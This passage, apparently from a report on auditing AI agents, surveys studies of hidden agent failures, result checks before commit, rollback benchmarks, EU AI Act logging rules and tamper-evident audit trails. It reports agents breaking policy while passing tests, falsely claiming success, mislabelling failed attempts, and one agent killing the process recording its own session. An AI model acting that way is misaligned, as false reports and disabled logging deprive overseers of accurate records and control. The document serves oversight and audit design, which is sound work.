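An agent can also break the rules and still leave the database in the right state. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and had GPT-5 review the transcripts. To pass, an agent had to follow company policy and describe it correctly, report data accurately, and perform the actions it claimed to have performed. It also had to respect the customer's wishes and answer their questions.

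Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one of these requirements. The table shows the success rate before and after removing those successes.

| Model | Retail, before and after | Airline, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79%, 58% | 60%, 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61%, 27% | 48%, 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68%, 16% | 40%, 9% |

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had rejected and agreed with about 94% of the rejections. This makes the violations credible but doesn't show how many GPT-5 missed. Advani's results for judges suggest that it may have missed some.

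The violations also differ in severity. Misquoting a refund rule is less serious than paying a refund that the rule prohibits, but both count as failures in the study. In the airline tasks, 35% of GPT-5's violations were actions that broke policy, and 30% were false statements about the policy. Mistral's model often invented flight details or miscalculated refunds. An auditor who compared only the final database with the expected one would find no gap in any of these runs.

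The simulated customer occasionally confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never carried out the action, but the run still counted as a success. *Locating Hidden Failures* reports a case of particular concern to auditors, in which an agent killed the process recording its own session and the benchmark still scored the task as solved.

### Robots that believe they have finished

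Researchers can make the same comparison with simulated robots by checking the positions of objects instead of a database. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 household tasks, such as turning on a lamp. The agent saw only camera images, got no signal that an action had worked, and had to report the result at the end. The researchers scored the state of the house and the report separately.

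Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B both reached the goal in about 40% of tasks in the house, but Doubao finished with a correct report in 37% of tasks and InternVL in only 17%. InternVL often kept moving around the house after reaching the goal. GPT-5.4 made a false report in 54% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 in 70%. Across the ten models the researchers examined in detail, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress.

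The researchers then told the agents when an object was too far away or their path was blocked. The share of tasks with both the right result and the right report rose by 13 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4 made far fewer false reports, but its success rate rose by less than one point, partly because it more often ran out of steps without reporting anything. Most business software returns some confirmation, so the original rates probably overstate the problem for agents outside robotics.

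*From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026) describes how one false record of success could affect later tasks. A simulated robot had to swap a mug and a cube. After each attempt, it saved a summary that it could look up before the next one, and the model controlling it labelled the attempt a success or a failure. A heavily compressed version of DeepSeek V3.1 succeeded in 75.5% of 306 attempts but labelled all of them successes. The robot's memory could therefore recommend a failed plan as one that had worked. The effect on later attempts was inconclusive. More memories slightly helped two models, while a third did slightly worse on the swap.

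### Errors that remain after the history is cleaned

An agent's next action depends on the history it reads, including its earlier tool calls and their results. Software that runs agents often shortens this history or removes mistakes from it. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a mistake disappears from the history but its effect stays in the system.

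In the first experiment, agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan with meals and venues. The researchers froze 319 runs after an agent had saved a wrong entry, edited the history in different ways, and let GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from the same point. They then measured how many of the next few entries, in most cases including the wrong one, were correct at the end.

- With the history unchanged, 50% were correct.
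- With an added note that named the mistake and gave the right value, 66% were correct. A meaningless note of the same length made almost no difference.
- With the history rewritten as if the agent had saved the right value, 44% were correct.

The rewritten history contained the right answer but led to worse results than the history with the original mistake. The model may have treated the entry as finished and left it alone, although this doesn't explain why results for other entries were also worse. The note and the rewritten action differ in whether they are true, but also in who appears to have written them, since the note appears to come from a user and the action from the agent itself.

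In a second experiment, using AppWorld, the researchers stopped each run just after a change to the database. They then controlled separately whether the database contained the change and whether the history contained a success message or an error. The table shows how often the models then completed the whole task.

| Message in the history | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
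|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Error | 45% | 38% |

A false message of either kind reduced the success rate. When the change was present but the history contained an error message, Claude Sonnet 5 often made the change again. In tasks that required adding a record, it created a second copy in 51% of runs, compared with 4% when the message was true. The researchers repeated the experiment with six more models, and the overall pattern was clear in six of the eight.

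The researchers introduced these errors deliberately, so the experiments don't show how often histories and databases disagree. Agents declared 1,074 of the original grid runs finished, and 393 of those (37%) contained a wrong value that the agent had saved. Each time, the system had stored exactly what the agent sent, so its acknowledgement was accurate, and a read-back that compared the stored value with the agent's instruction would have found no error.

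*The Cost of Failure* (2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. Deleting failed steps from an agent's history improved its results, and inserting them lowered its success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than inserting neutral text of the same length. But those steps had failed to execute, and a command that fails to run usually changes nothing, so deleting it from the history hides nothing the agent needs to know. Software should therefore check whether a failed step changed anything before removing it from an agent's history.

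## Experiments on checking the result before the next step

Checking the database after each step can stop an agent from building on a mistake, but by then other people and programs may have seen the result. Zhang and colleagues built EffectMatch to check earlier where it can, by running an operation inside a database transaction and comparing the changes with the ones someone approved before making them permanent.

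In the running example, a company's application approves changing the status of invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid", and an agent sends the matching database command. The database has a trigger, a program that runs automatically when a certain table changes, and it adds a row to a table of notifications. The command returns success, although nobody approved the notification. Reading the invoice back would show "paid", as expected, but would not reveal the added notification.

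### Comparing two collections of changes

EffectMatch compares an approved outcome, A, with an executed outcome, E. A contains the lasting changes that the application accepts for this operation, and E contains the changes the operation made. Both are multisets, which are collections where the order doesn't matter but repeats count. If repeats didn't count, paying a refund twice would look the same as paying it once. For the invoice:

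- A = {invoice 4711: pending → paid}
- E = {invoice 4711: pending → paid, new notification for 4711}

The verdict is *exact* if the system can establish that E is complete and equals A. It is *diverged* if E is complete but differs from A because a change is extra, missing or wrong. It is *indeterminate* if the system can't establish that E includes every change. The verdict for the invoice operation is *diverged*.

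The verdict also depends on how A and E describe changes. If a program changes a balance from $100 to $0 and then back to $100, a list of writes has two entries, but a list of net differences is empty. A comparison that only counts new rows can't distinguish a correct import of 200 customers from one that contains a wrong name. The organisation has to choose the level of detail before the operation runs.

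### From approval to commit

For a database that the organisation controls, EffectMatch works as follows:

1. It ties the approval to its source, the current state of the task, the version of the plan and a single use. If the company blocks the vendor after approving the payment, the approval no longer counts. EffectMatch marks the approval as used before the first step that could change anything, so a crash can't make it available again.
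2. It looks for every route by which the operation could make a lasting change. It must be able to observe each route, such as a table or a trigger, or block it, such as network access. If it finds a route that it can't classify, it refuses to run the operation.
3. It runs the command in a transaction and holds the transaction open. Recording triggers on the watched tables log every write, including writes by other triggers.
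4. It compares E with A.
5. If they match, it checks again that the approval, the data and the database settings are still valid, and commits. Otherwise it rolls everything back.
6. It saves the outcome permanently. A program that wants to start a dependent task must read this record first, and may continue only if it finds a confirmed exact result.

In the example, EffectMatch rolls back both changes, so the invoice is still "pending" and the notification doesn't exist. A later program that would have reconciled the invoice reads the record and stops. The approved change hasn't happened either, so there is still a gap, but it is visible in the record.

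### Tests with planted faults

To test the system, Zhang and colleagues wrote the approved outcome, A, by hand for each of twelve business tasks in shopping, customer support and travel. They based each outcome on the customer's request, the starting data and the business rules. In one task, a customer ordered a phone and a phone case. The phone has been delivered but the case hasn't shipped, and the customer wants to cancel whatever hasn't shipped. In the approved outcome, the case is cancelled, its price of 35 is refunded to the original payment methods and the phone's part of the order is unchanged.

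The researchers then planted four kinds of fault by skipping a write, repeating a write, altering an amount, or changing an unrelated field such as an email address. This gave 48 combinations of task and fault. The repeated write did no harm in nine of them, because the data still ended up as approved. The other 39 produced wrong data. The researchers ran each combination three times, and EffectMatch rejected all 117 wrong results and accepted all 27 harmless ones.

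The main baseline worked on a private copy of the data and discarded that copy if any tool returned an error. It saved all 117 wrong results, because no tool returned an error for them, and discarded 12 of the 27 harmless results.

A larger test used 206 tasks, with three runs of each task in each condition:

| Runs (618 in each cell) | No check | Discard on tool error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
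| No fault: right result at the end | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| Skipped write: wrong result saved | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Repeated write: wrong result saved | 138 | 138 | 0 |

In this test, A was a saved copy of an earlier fault-free run. The test therefore shows that EffectMatch can enforce a target, but not that anyone could have written the target in advance. The zeros are also unsurprising, since a program that rejects every difference will catch any fault that changes the data it compares. The baseline results are more informative. None of the 138 harmful repeats caused a tool error, so a workflow that waits for errors would have missed them all.

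On three further database tasks, ordinary transactions committed all 27 wrong results because each command ran without error. AgentSpec, a rule-based checker that inspected the commands before they ran, also let all 27 through. The faults came from triggers, so the commands looked the same as in a correct run. AgentSpec blocked every unapproved write that the researchers put into the command itself.

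Another experiment shows why a more capable reviewer wouldn't solve this problem. The researchers made 38 pairs of operations, one correct and one with a hidden extra change, and gave a reviewer identical information about both. The reviewer has to treat the two alike, so whenever it allows the correct operation, it also allows the faulty one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol allowed 8 pairs and held back 30, which would have let through 8 hidden changes and stopped 30 correct operations. Comparing the changes after execution distinguished the correct operation from the faulty one in all 38 pairs.

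### Removing one safeguard at a time

The researchers also ran ablations, which remove one part of a system to test what it contributes. In six targeted tests, the full system stopped the fault in all 20 runs, and the reduced system let it through in all 20. For example, without the single-use rule, a reused approval caused a second external effect. Without the saved verdict, a dependent task started after EffectMatch had found a mismatch. Without the link between the check and the data it covered, EffectMatch checked an invoice marked "paid" and then committed a substitute marked "cancelled".

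Each fault was designed to hit the missing part, so 20 identical results are close to one demonstration repeated 20 times. They show that the parts do different jobs, but not how often an organisation would need each one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler check inside the transaction could also reject an extra write if it had the same approved target and a full view of the changes.

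### Tasks that depend on each other

A further 80 cases tested plans in which some tasks depend on others. The plans had four shapes, such as a chain or several tasks that feed into one, and the researchers disrupted each shape in four ways, with five examples of each combination. If EffectMatch found an obstacle before starting, it changed nothing. If a task failed partway through, it kept the results of completed tasks and stopped the failed task and everything that depended on it. In all 80 cases, the report it passed on matched the saved data. A plan can still end partly completed, but the next program would receive a record of which tasks were missing.

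Crashes can also cause the opposite problem, where the work is finished but the record is missing. In 90 runs, the researchers stopped the program after it had saved the business data but before it had saved the verdict. The data was correct every time, but no dependent task started. Holding back dependent tasks is safer for payments, but it leaves a restriction in place until someone reconciles the records.

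### The cost in time and lost work

On 18 business tasks, EffectMatch added a median of 1.08 milliseconds. That made the operations about four times slower, but they originally took less than a millisecond. Checking all the routes in a PostgreSQL database raised the median time for another operation from 13 to 29 milliseconds. An agent usually takes far longer than that to generate a tool call. Locking may be a bigger concern on a busy system, because EffectMatch locks the tables it watches until the transaction ends, and other programs may have to wait.

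The researchers also ran live agents 108 times on six tasks, using EffectMatch in 54 of the runs. The agents produced the right data every time, so EffectMatch had no mistakes to catch. But in 3 of the 54 runs, the agent did not call the tool that ends a task, so the correct result stayed in a private copy and was not saved. The researchers changed the software to run the final check automatically and repeated the three runs, and the results were then saved correctly.

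### Who writes the approved outcome

The hardest part of using EffectMatch is writing A. The researchers implemented only three of the 21 database tasks in a public collection. Ten of the others needed further support, such as for setup steps, and five required new functions, triggers or access policies, which the system couldn't yet compare. One of the three implemented tasks was ambiguous, since its detailed instructions implied nine employees but its last sentence gave the number as ten, and the researchers chose nine. They had picked the twelve business tasks partly because the requests left no choices open.

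Zhang and colleagues reply that the organisation's own business rules can compute A. For example, a rule for cancelling unshipped items works for any order. They insist that the agent must not write A from its own tool call, because the check would then be "self-attestation". This is a good answer for routine operations such as refunds and releases, but it is less convincing for open-ended requests, where the organisation may be using an agent because nobody has written the rules.

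An exact verdict is also only as reliable as A. If Citibank's staff had written that $7.8 million in interest should leave the bank, a comparison before the Revlon payment would have found the extra $894 million, but if software had derived A from the fields the maker filled in, the payment would have matched A and the comparison would have missed the error.

### Services that can't hold a change

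A bank can hold a transaction open in its own ledger, but it usually can't do so at an outside company. Where EffectMatch controls all requests to an outside service, it builds each one from A and reads the result back. Where it has less control, it limits what it can and gathers whatever evidence is available. If the reply to a payment request gets lost and EffectMatch can't establish what happened, it returns a verdict of indeterminate, doesn't resend the request, and keeps dependent tasks blocked.

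Checking the result before the next step doesn't undo an effect that has already happened. In one test, an outside service made an extra change in all 20 runs. EffectMatch detected it and stopped the dependent tasks, but the change remained. Zhang and colleagues argue that reversing such a change is a new action that needs its own approval. That is reasonable, because a reversal can also do harm, but it doesn't help someone who has already received a wrong message.

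Reading data back from an outside service also doesn't always show who changed it. In tests on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, EffectMatch detected an altered title in all 40 runs, but the title alone didn't show whether the agent's request or someone else had altered it.

Holding irreversible steps until the end, as *Atomix* does, avoids some of these problems if someone labels the steps correctly. When *Atomix* deliberately mislabeled an email tool, 300 of 500 messages that should have been held were sent. If a task has two irreversible steps at different companies, the second can still fail after the first has gone through.

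### Changes in the files behind an approved file

An approval can also cover only part of what an operation reads. Software teams often approve a deployment, which puts new software into service, by approving one file of commands. Those commands read other files, such as a list of access permissions. If one of those other files changes, the digest of the approved file stays the same.

*When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) examined the histories of 20 public software projects. Of 542 commits (saved sets of changes) that altered at least one file the approved operation would read, 296 (54.6%) left the approved file unchanged. These commits were ordinary development, though people could exploit such gaps deliberately.

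The sample can't be used to estimate how common the problem is across all projects, because Hossen searched GitHub with 31 queries designed to find files that rely on others. He examined 30 of the 141 candidates in detail and kept 20, all of which relied on other files. One project accounted for 130 of the 296 commits, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. Allowing for the differences between projects gives a 95% interval of 36% to 71%. The count includes even trivial edits to a file. It covers edits rather than deployments, so it doesn't measure how often a team ran something it hadn't approved.

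A team can avoid the problem by approving a snapshot of the whole project and running exactly that snapshot. But any later edit requires a new approval, which doesn't suit an approval meant to last for weeks. The team can instead tie the approval to every file the operation reads. In these projects, that would have required a new approval after about one commit in ten. Tying it only to the main file would have required a new approval after about one commit in 21, but would have missed the 296 changes.

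Hossen asked two coding agents to list the files for approval records, and in 59 of 62 runs the records covered all the relevant files the agents had been given. But for one deployment, 16 runs produced five different sets of files. Two of them left out all 42 configuration files that determined what the deployment would create, and their records looked as valid as the others. Hossen therefore recommends taking the list from a source that the checking program can verify, such as the deployment tool's record of its inputs.

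### Undoing an agent's work

When a check comes too late to prevent a mistake, the speed of the rollback is rarely the problem. *Cordon* (2026) tests a system that stages an agent's changes before committing them. In 15 trials, the system took a median of about 4 milliseconds to undo file changes.

Restoring the old state can destroy other people's work, as Garcia-Molina and Salem warned in their flight-booking example. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, had a program edit a file and then simulated a later edit by a colleague. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits every time. Merging the versions kept the colleague's edit if it was in a different paragraph. If both edits were on the same line, the software left the decision to a person. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had since added. The database then matched its original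 state, so a check against that state would have passed. These were small tests on one computer, chosen to reveal such problems.

Undoing several steps is harder for agents. In one test in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. The paper's method, which logs each action and looks up the one that reverses it, succeeded in two of three runs, while two ordinary agents failed all three. With a more advanced model, every method failed all three runs, but three runs are too few to show which model is better. The method assumes that a tool with no known reversal has no side effects, which is wrong for a tool that sends email.

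In June 2026, *Always-On Agents* reported that researchers had proposed ways to roll back agents' work but had almost never measured how well agents recover. Two sets of tests measured this that autumn.

In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents at different moments in simulated business services. The table shows how often two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, recovered in four workflows, counting only tasks they could complete when no fault occurred.

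| When the fault occurred | Retry | Retry with idempotency keys | Check, then retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the reply | 43% | 46% | 75% |

Keys helped so little after a lost reply because most of the services ignored them. Across the twelve workflows, only three services recognised keys, and recovery was 33%. When the researchers added support to all twelve, recovery rose to 97%, so the limit was mostly in the services rather than the models. A fault partway through was harder to recover from because the agent also needed a way to repair the half-finished change. An interrupted operation could leave a lock file that blocked every retry. Sah and colleagues added the check-then-retry method after their main study, so its results are more tentative.

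These faults came from outside the agent. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, studied mistakes that agents had made themselves, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line. They restored the simulated system to the moment after each of 129 mistakes and let other models continue. To recover fully, a model had to correct the mistake and finish the task without damaging other data. If there was a customer, it also had to tell them about the mistake.

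The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered fully in 16% of its runs without help and 27% with a repair plan. Some mistakes were impossible to fix, and the researchers knew of no fix for many others. Where they had confirmed that a fix existed, the best model recovered fully in only 54% of runs with a plan. Most models did no better when told that a mistake had happened, or even where it was. Ten of the twelve models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and some dated from 2024, so the averages probably understate what current commercial agents can do.

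The usual measure of success also missed many of these mistakes. Of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test in AppWorld, the simulated set of personal apps, 40 left the original mistake in place, including some duplicate payments. Dokme and colleagues also examined 30 task histories from another benchmark step by step to find when the mistake could no longer be fixed. In 14 it was still fixable at the end, but in nine it was permanent as soon as the agent made it.

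## What laws, standards and designs require an audit trail to record

Dokme and colleagues could work out when an agent's mistake became permanent because they had the full history of each task. A company that wants to do the same needs an audit trail that records the effects of each decision as well as the decision itself. Laws and standards differ in how much of an action and its effects must be recorded, and the EU's AI Act leaves much of this open.

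### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that score people's credit or screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people monitor the system and recognise when it poses a risk or has changed substantially.

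The article doesn't list the events to record. A provider, the company that supplies the system, could argue that a log of inputs, recommendations and errors is enough, even if it omits what happened next in the customer's ledger. A regulator could reply that monitoring a system that acts on accounts requires knowing the results. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying the article, which may settle the question.

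Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The list does not include any arrest the police make because of a match, or any later release.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, or stop the system. It doesn't require them to record that they did so, or to check the systems that had already acted on the output. If a reviewer reverses a recommendation to freeze an account after the block is in the ledger, the block stays there until someone removes it.

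activeMind.legal's *Article 19* requires providers to keep automatic logs for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both must do so only "to the extent such logs are under their control". In the bank example, the card processor may be neither a provider nor a deployer, in which case these articles would not require it to keep its record of switching the card on.

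A six-month retention period can also be too short. An officer in North Carolina stopped Rotesha McNeil more than eight months after the court had struck her warrant. By then, a log of the failed removal could have been deleted under a six-month policy. The Act requires a period appropriate to the system's purpose, which is a good argument for keeping records of a restriction at least until someone confirms that it has ended.

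None of these four articles applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

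The four articles may not apply to the bank's fraud model, even though it can lock customers out of their money. According to Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services*, a system whose main purpose is to detect fraud doesn't count as high-risk, and one that detects money laundering ordinarily doesn't either. The bank's record-keeping could therefore be left to financial services law and its own policies.

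### Following a securities order to its execution

Older US rules for securities trading are much more specific. Rule 17a-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to keep a memorandum of every order, "whether executed or unexecuted". It must show the terms, the account, the time the order arrived, the execution price and, where feasible, the time of execution or cancellation. An unexecuted order therefore still leaves a record, in which the execution price is visibly missing.

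In 2012 the SEC extended this across firms by adopting Rule 613, which led to a central database called the Consolidated Audit Trail. Under the rule, brokers and exchanges report when they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order, and identifiers link the reports. When one firm passes an order to another, the sender reports sending it and the receiver reports receiving it. If only the sender's report arrives, the database shows the gap. A similar rule for court orders would have exposed dismissals that left Odyssey and never reached eWarrants.

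Even these records centre on execution. Other records cover settlement, when securities and money change hands and the buyer becomes the owner, usually on the next business day.

The approach would also be hard to apply to AI agents. Securities orders come in a limited number of standard forms, and the SEC can require every broker and exchange to report, but an office agent may send commands to dozens of companies in different formats, with no common regulator. A central database of everything agents do would be a serious privacy risk.

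### Work on standards for agents

NIST's general catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, requires audit records to show what happened, when and where, what caused it, who was involved and the outcome. It also requires organisations to review their records. The outcome requirement goes further than the text of Article 12, but a program can satisfy it by writing "success" when it receives an acknowledgement.

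By mid-2026 NIST was planning versions of these controls for AI systems, including groups of agents. It had also launched an agent standards initiative, and its cybersecurity centre was studying how existing identification and authorisation methods could apply to agents. This work has not yet produced a required set of log fields for agents.

A log is of little use if it can't distinguish an agent from the employee whose login the agent uses, which may have been the case at Railway. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent adds a cryptographic signature to its web requests so that the receiving site can verify their source. A signature like this would have helped Railway establish whether an agent sent the deletion request, but not whether a person had asked for the deletion. For that, the request also needs a credential that names the person and limits what the agent may do for them.

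A meeting of AI safety experts in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One of them, auditability, means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, during a task and afterwards. Under the guidance, developers should log inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. Organisations that deploy agents should protect the logs and set up alerts. The principles are voluntary, and "outcomes" is as open to interpretation as NIST's wording.

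### What two designs for agents record

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a system that stores eight kinds of information about each action. Four cover the steps from proposal to execution: the tool call the model proposed, the policy checks, the human approval and the exact command that ran. A fifth records the action's effects. The other three identify the documents and environment the agent used, its software versions, and any other agent that delegated the task. The approval entry includes the prompt shown to the approver, which most case systems discard.

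The effects entry can be a comparison of the data before and after, an error, an outside system's response or just the value the tool returned. A returned value is only an acknowledgement, so two companies could both follow the design while only one had evidence that an account was open.

Erik P submitted *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The submission proposes a checkpoint between an agent and its tools. The checkpoint verifies the agent's identity and permissions, allows or denies the action, and signs a receipt. It signs one even when it denies the action, so an auditor can distinguish a refusal from a lost instruction. The receipt has twelve fields, including the time, the tool and a digest of the instruction, but none for the result. It could prove that the bank authorised a release, but not that the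 ledger removed the block. Erik P has applied for patents on related systems and so has an interest in the idea.

Both designs leave out the agent's reasoning, which the Singapore guidance would include. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that reasoning text varies between models and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that model providers may prohibit customers from logging it. Leaving it out matters little for establishing what happened to the account, but more for establishing why. If the PocketOS agent had noted before the deletion that the volume belonged to staging, that note would have been better evidence than its later explanation. A company that stores such notes should label them as model-generated text so that nobody mistakes them for a record of events.

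### Who should write the entries

An agent that writes its own log can record a false claim of success. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) warns that the system that acted may also generate the explanation and the check used to justify its action. The usual solution is to have separate software write the log. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes code that wraps around each tool call and makes an entry before the call, after it, and if it fails. The model cannot reword these entries. The agent's login should also not be able to change the log or stop the logging program, since one agent in an earlier experiment killed the process that was recording it.

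This works only for actions that pass through the wrapper. A wrapper around a list of approved tools could have missed the PocketOS agent's deletion command, for example. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their recorder cannot record actions that bypass it. They suggest running the recorder on hardware that can prove which software is running, but have not tested this. A company can also block every route the recorder doesn't cover, roughly as EffectMatch does when it refuses to run an operation.

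A wrapper also can record only what the tool returned, so if the tool falsely returns "sent", the wrapper will record that. A separate program that can read the affected system but not change it should therefore check whether the action took place.

### A complete record of the account release

None of these laws and designs clearly requires a read-back. The example below shows what a full record of the bank's release could look like if the card processor accepted its instruction but never carried it out.

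| Field | Entry for case 4471 | Gaps it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Thursday 5 March: the customer uploads the sale contract and asks the bank to release the account and card. | None alone, but it shows how long the customer has waited |
| Recommendation | Friday, 10:02: "lift block", with the score, the model version and a digest of the input. | Nothing done, if no review follows |
| What the reviewer was shown | 14:08: a saved copy of the screen, with the account, the card, the contract and the recommendation. | Something else done, if the screen described a different operation |
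| Approval | 14:10: the reviewer's name, "remove block 17 from the current account and switch on its debit card", and a deadline of 15:00. | None alone, but later fields need it for comparison |
| Dispatch | 14:11: instruction 4471-1 to the ledger and 4471-2 to the card processor, with their full contents. | Nothing done, something else done, only part done, done twice, done late |
| Acknowledgement | 14:11: "completed" from the ledger, "accepted" from the card processor. | Nothing done or only part done, if a system refuses; done late, if it gives the time of execution |
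| Read-back | 14:15 and 15:00: block 17 is gone, but the card is still off. | Nothing done, something else done, only part done, done late, reported as done but not done |
| Reconciliation | Saturday, 02:00: the card is still off. The program assigns the case to a named employee. | All six, if it compares histories in both directions |

The approval specifies the exact operation, so a program can identify the card as part of the release. It also sets a deadline, which the program needs to detect a late release.

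The shared identifier, 4471, connects records in three systems. The instruction numbers also serve as idempotency keys and help an auditor explain repeats. Two different numbers for the same operation suggest that the program treated one approval as two instructions.

If the program sends the wrong account number, a read-back can miss part of the error. Reading back the current account would show that it is still blocked, but not that the ledger had unblocked the savings account instead. To find that, the nightly program has to look for an approval for each change as well as an effect for each approval. It also needs each account's history, not just its latest balance and status. If the ledger removed a new block by mistake and another team put it back, only the history would show both changes.

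Each entry also needs two timestamps, one for when the event happened and one for when the entry was written, to expose backdated entries like the dismissal in Messiejah Bradley's case.

### Logs that nobody reads

A complete record does not help if nobody reads it, as happened with the military's report on its unknown queue and Anthropic's test logs before September. Louisiana did not even track its late releases. The best solution is to have software check the records. In the example, a program compares the card's status with the approval at 15:00 and opens a task for a named employee if they differ. At the 1% failure rate used earlier, a bank with 1,000 five-step releases a day would get about 49 alerts, which a small team could investigate.

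The team could not cope if the program flagged every trivial difference, such as the missing labels in the English study of infusions, so someone has to decide which differences matter, and may choose badly. The comparison program can also stop running without anyone noticing, so it should report every night, even when the result is "1,000 releases checked, 0 differences". Without that report, the team could not tell whether the program had found no differences or had crashed.

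### A hash chain with three entries

An auditor also needs to know whether anyone has changed the record since. A *hash chain* makes later changes visible by linking the entries through their digests. Each new entry includes the digest of the entry before it, and the program computes the new digest from both:

digest of entry *n* = H(text of entry *n*, digest of entry *n* − 1)

Here H is the hash function, which computes the digest. Changing a single character of the text gives a completely different digest, and with a good function it is practically impossible to find another text with the same one. The digests below are invented and shortened to three characters. SHA-256, the function used in the Flight Recorder, produces digests of 64 characters.

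| Entry | Text | Previous digest | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:10, reviewer approves release | 000 | 7c2 |
| 2 | 14:11, release sent to ledger | 7c2 | e19 |
| 3 | 14:15, ledger shows no block | e19 | 4b8 |

Suppose someone later changes the time in entry 1 to 13:10. Entry 1's digest becomes, say, 03d, but entry 2 still contains 7c2, so a checking program finds the mismatch. The person could put 03d into entry 2, but that changes entry 2's digest, which then no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. If they also update entry 3, the chain is consistent again, but it now ends in a digest other than 4b8. Anyone who wrote down 4b8 on Friday can tell that the log has changed.

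A copy of the last digest therefore has to be kept somewhere the person can't alter it, such as with a regulator. Otherwise, they could rewrite the whole chain. They could also change or delete entry 3 alone, because no later entry contains its digest.

A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. Suppose the workflow program sends the release again at 14:20, removes a new block and fails to make an entry. The chain still has the same three entries and digests, and it passes every check. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the missing event never received a number.

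The chain also cannot reveal an entry that was false from the start. Suppose the account was still blocked at 14:15, but a faulty program wrote "ledger shows no block". The program would compute the digest from the false text, and the chain would protect that entry as well as a true one. In both cases, an auditor can find the error only by comparing the log with another source, such as the ledger's own history.

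Most of the gaps in the cases described so far came from missing or wrong instructions or from misleading replies, not from someone altering a log afterwards. A hash chain would not have exposed the Revlon payment or the orders in the unknown queue. It is more useful in the dispute that follows, when the people who control the log may have a reason to change it.

### How the Flight Recorder performed

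Bindschaedler and colleagues attacked a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions and added their protections one at a time. The table shows how often the system detected each attack.

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain plus sealed batches | Plus public copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
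| Keep two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed one in ten edits and one in ten deletions because one of the positions was the last entry. The recorder closes this gap by sealing each batch of 100 entries, combining their digests into a single digest called a Merkle root. A changed entry then no longer matches the sealed batch.

In the last attack, the operator keeps two versions of the log and shows each to a different party. Each version is internally consistent, so neither party can detect the deception by checking its own. The recorder prevents this by publishing a digest for each batch on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain, so that only one of the two versions can match the published digests.

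Like EffectMatch's perfect scores, these percentages follow almost entirely from the design, so any correctly built system of this kind would get about the same results. They also apply only to entries made before an attacker takes over the computer, because after that the attacker can write anything. If the agent produces one event a second, a batch takes 100 seconds to fill, and its entries are less protected until it does.

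A blockchain is also more than many organisations need. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that storage that can't be overwritten is enough for internal audits, and that two companies that trust the same outside service could use it to timestamp their digests. They did not test these alternatives. A bank that already reports to a regulator could probably get most of the benefit by sending the regulator one digest a day.

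In a separate test of how easily an investigator could find relevant entries, the researchers planted a failure and looked for the policy check behind it. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the labelled fields returned only the correct entry. The researchers chose both the failure and the questions, and a mature commercial logging system would have been a tougher comparison than a plain log. Still, the result supports recording each step in its own field rather than in free text.

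### Cost and privacy

Storage is a small part of the cost of logging every step. The full Flight Recorder used 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for the plain log, so 100,000 events take up about 51 megabytes instead of 27. Recording an event took a median of 48 millionths of a second, compared with 20 for the plain log. At the study's assumed prices, publishing the digests for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

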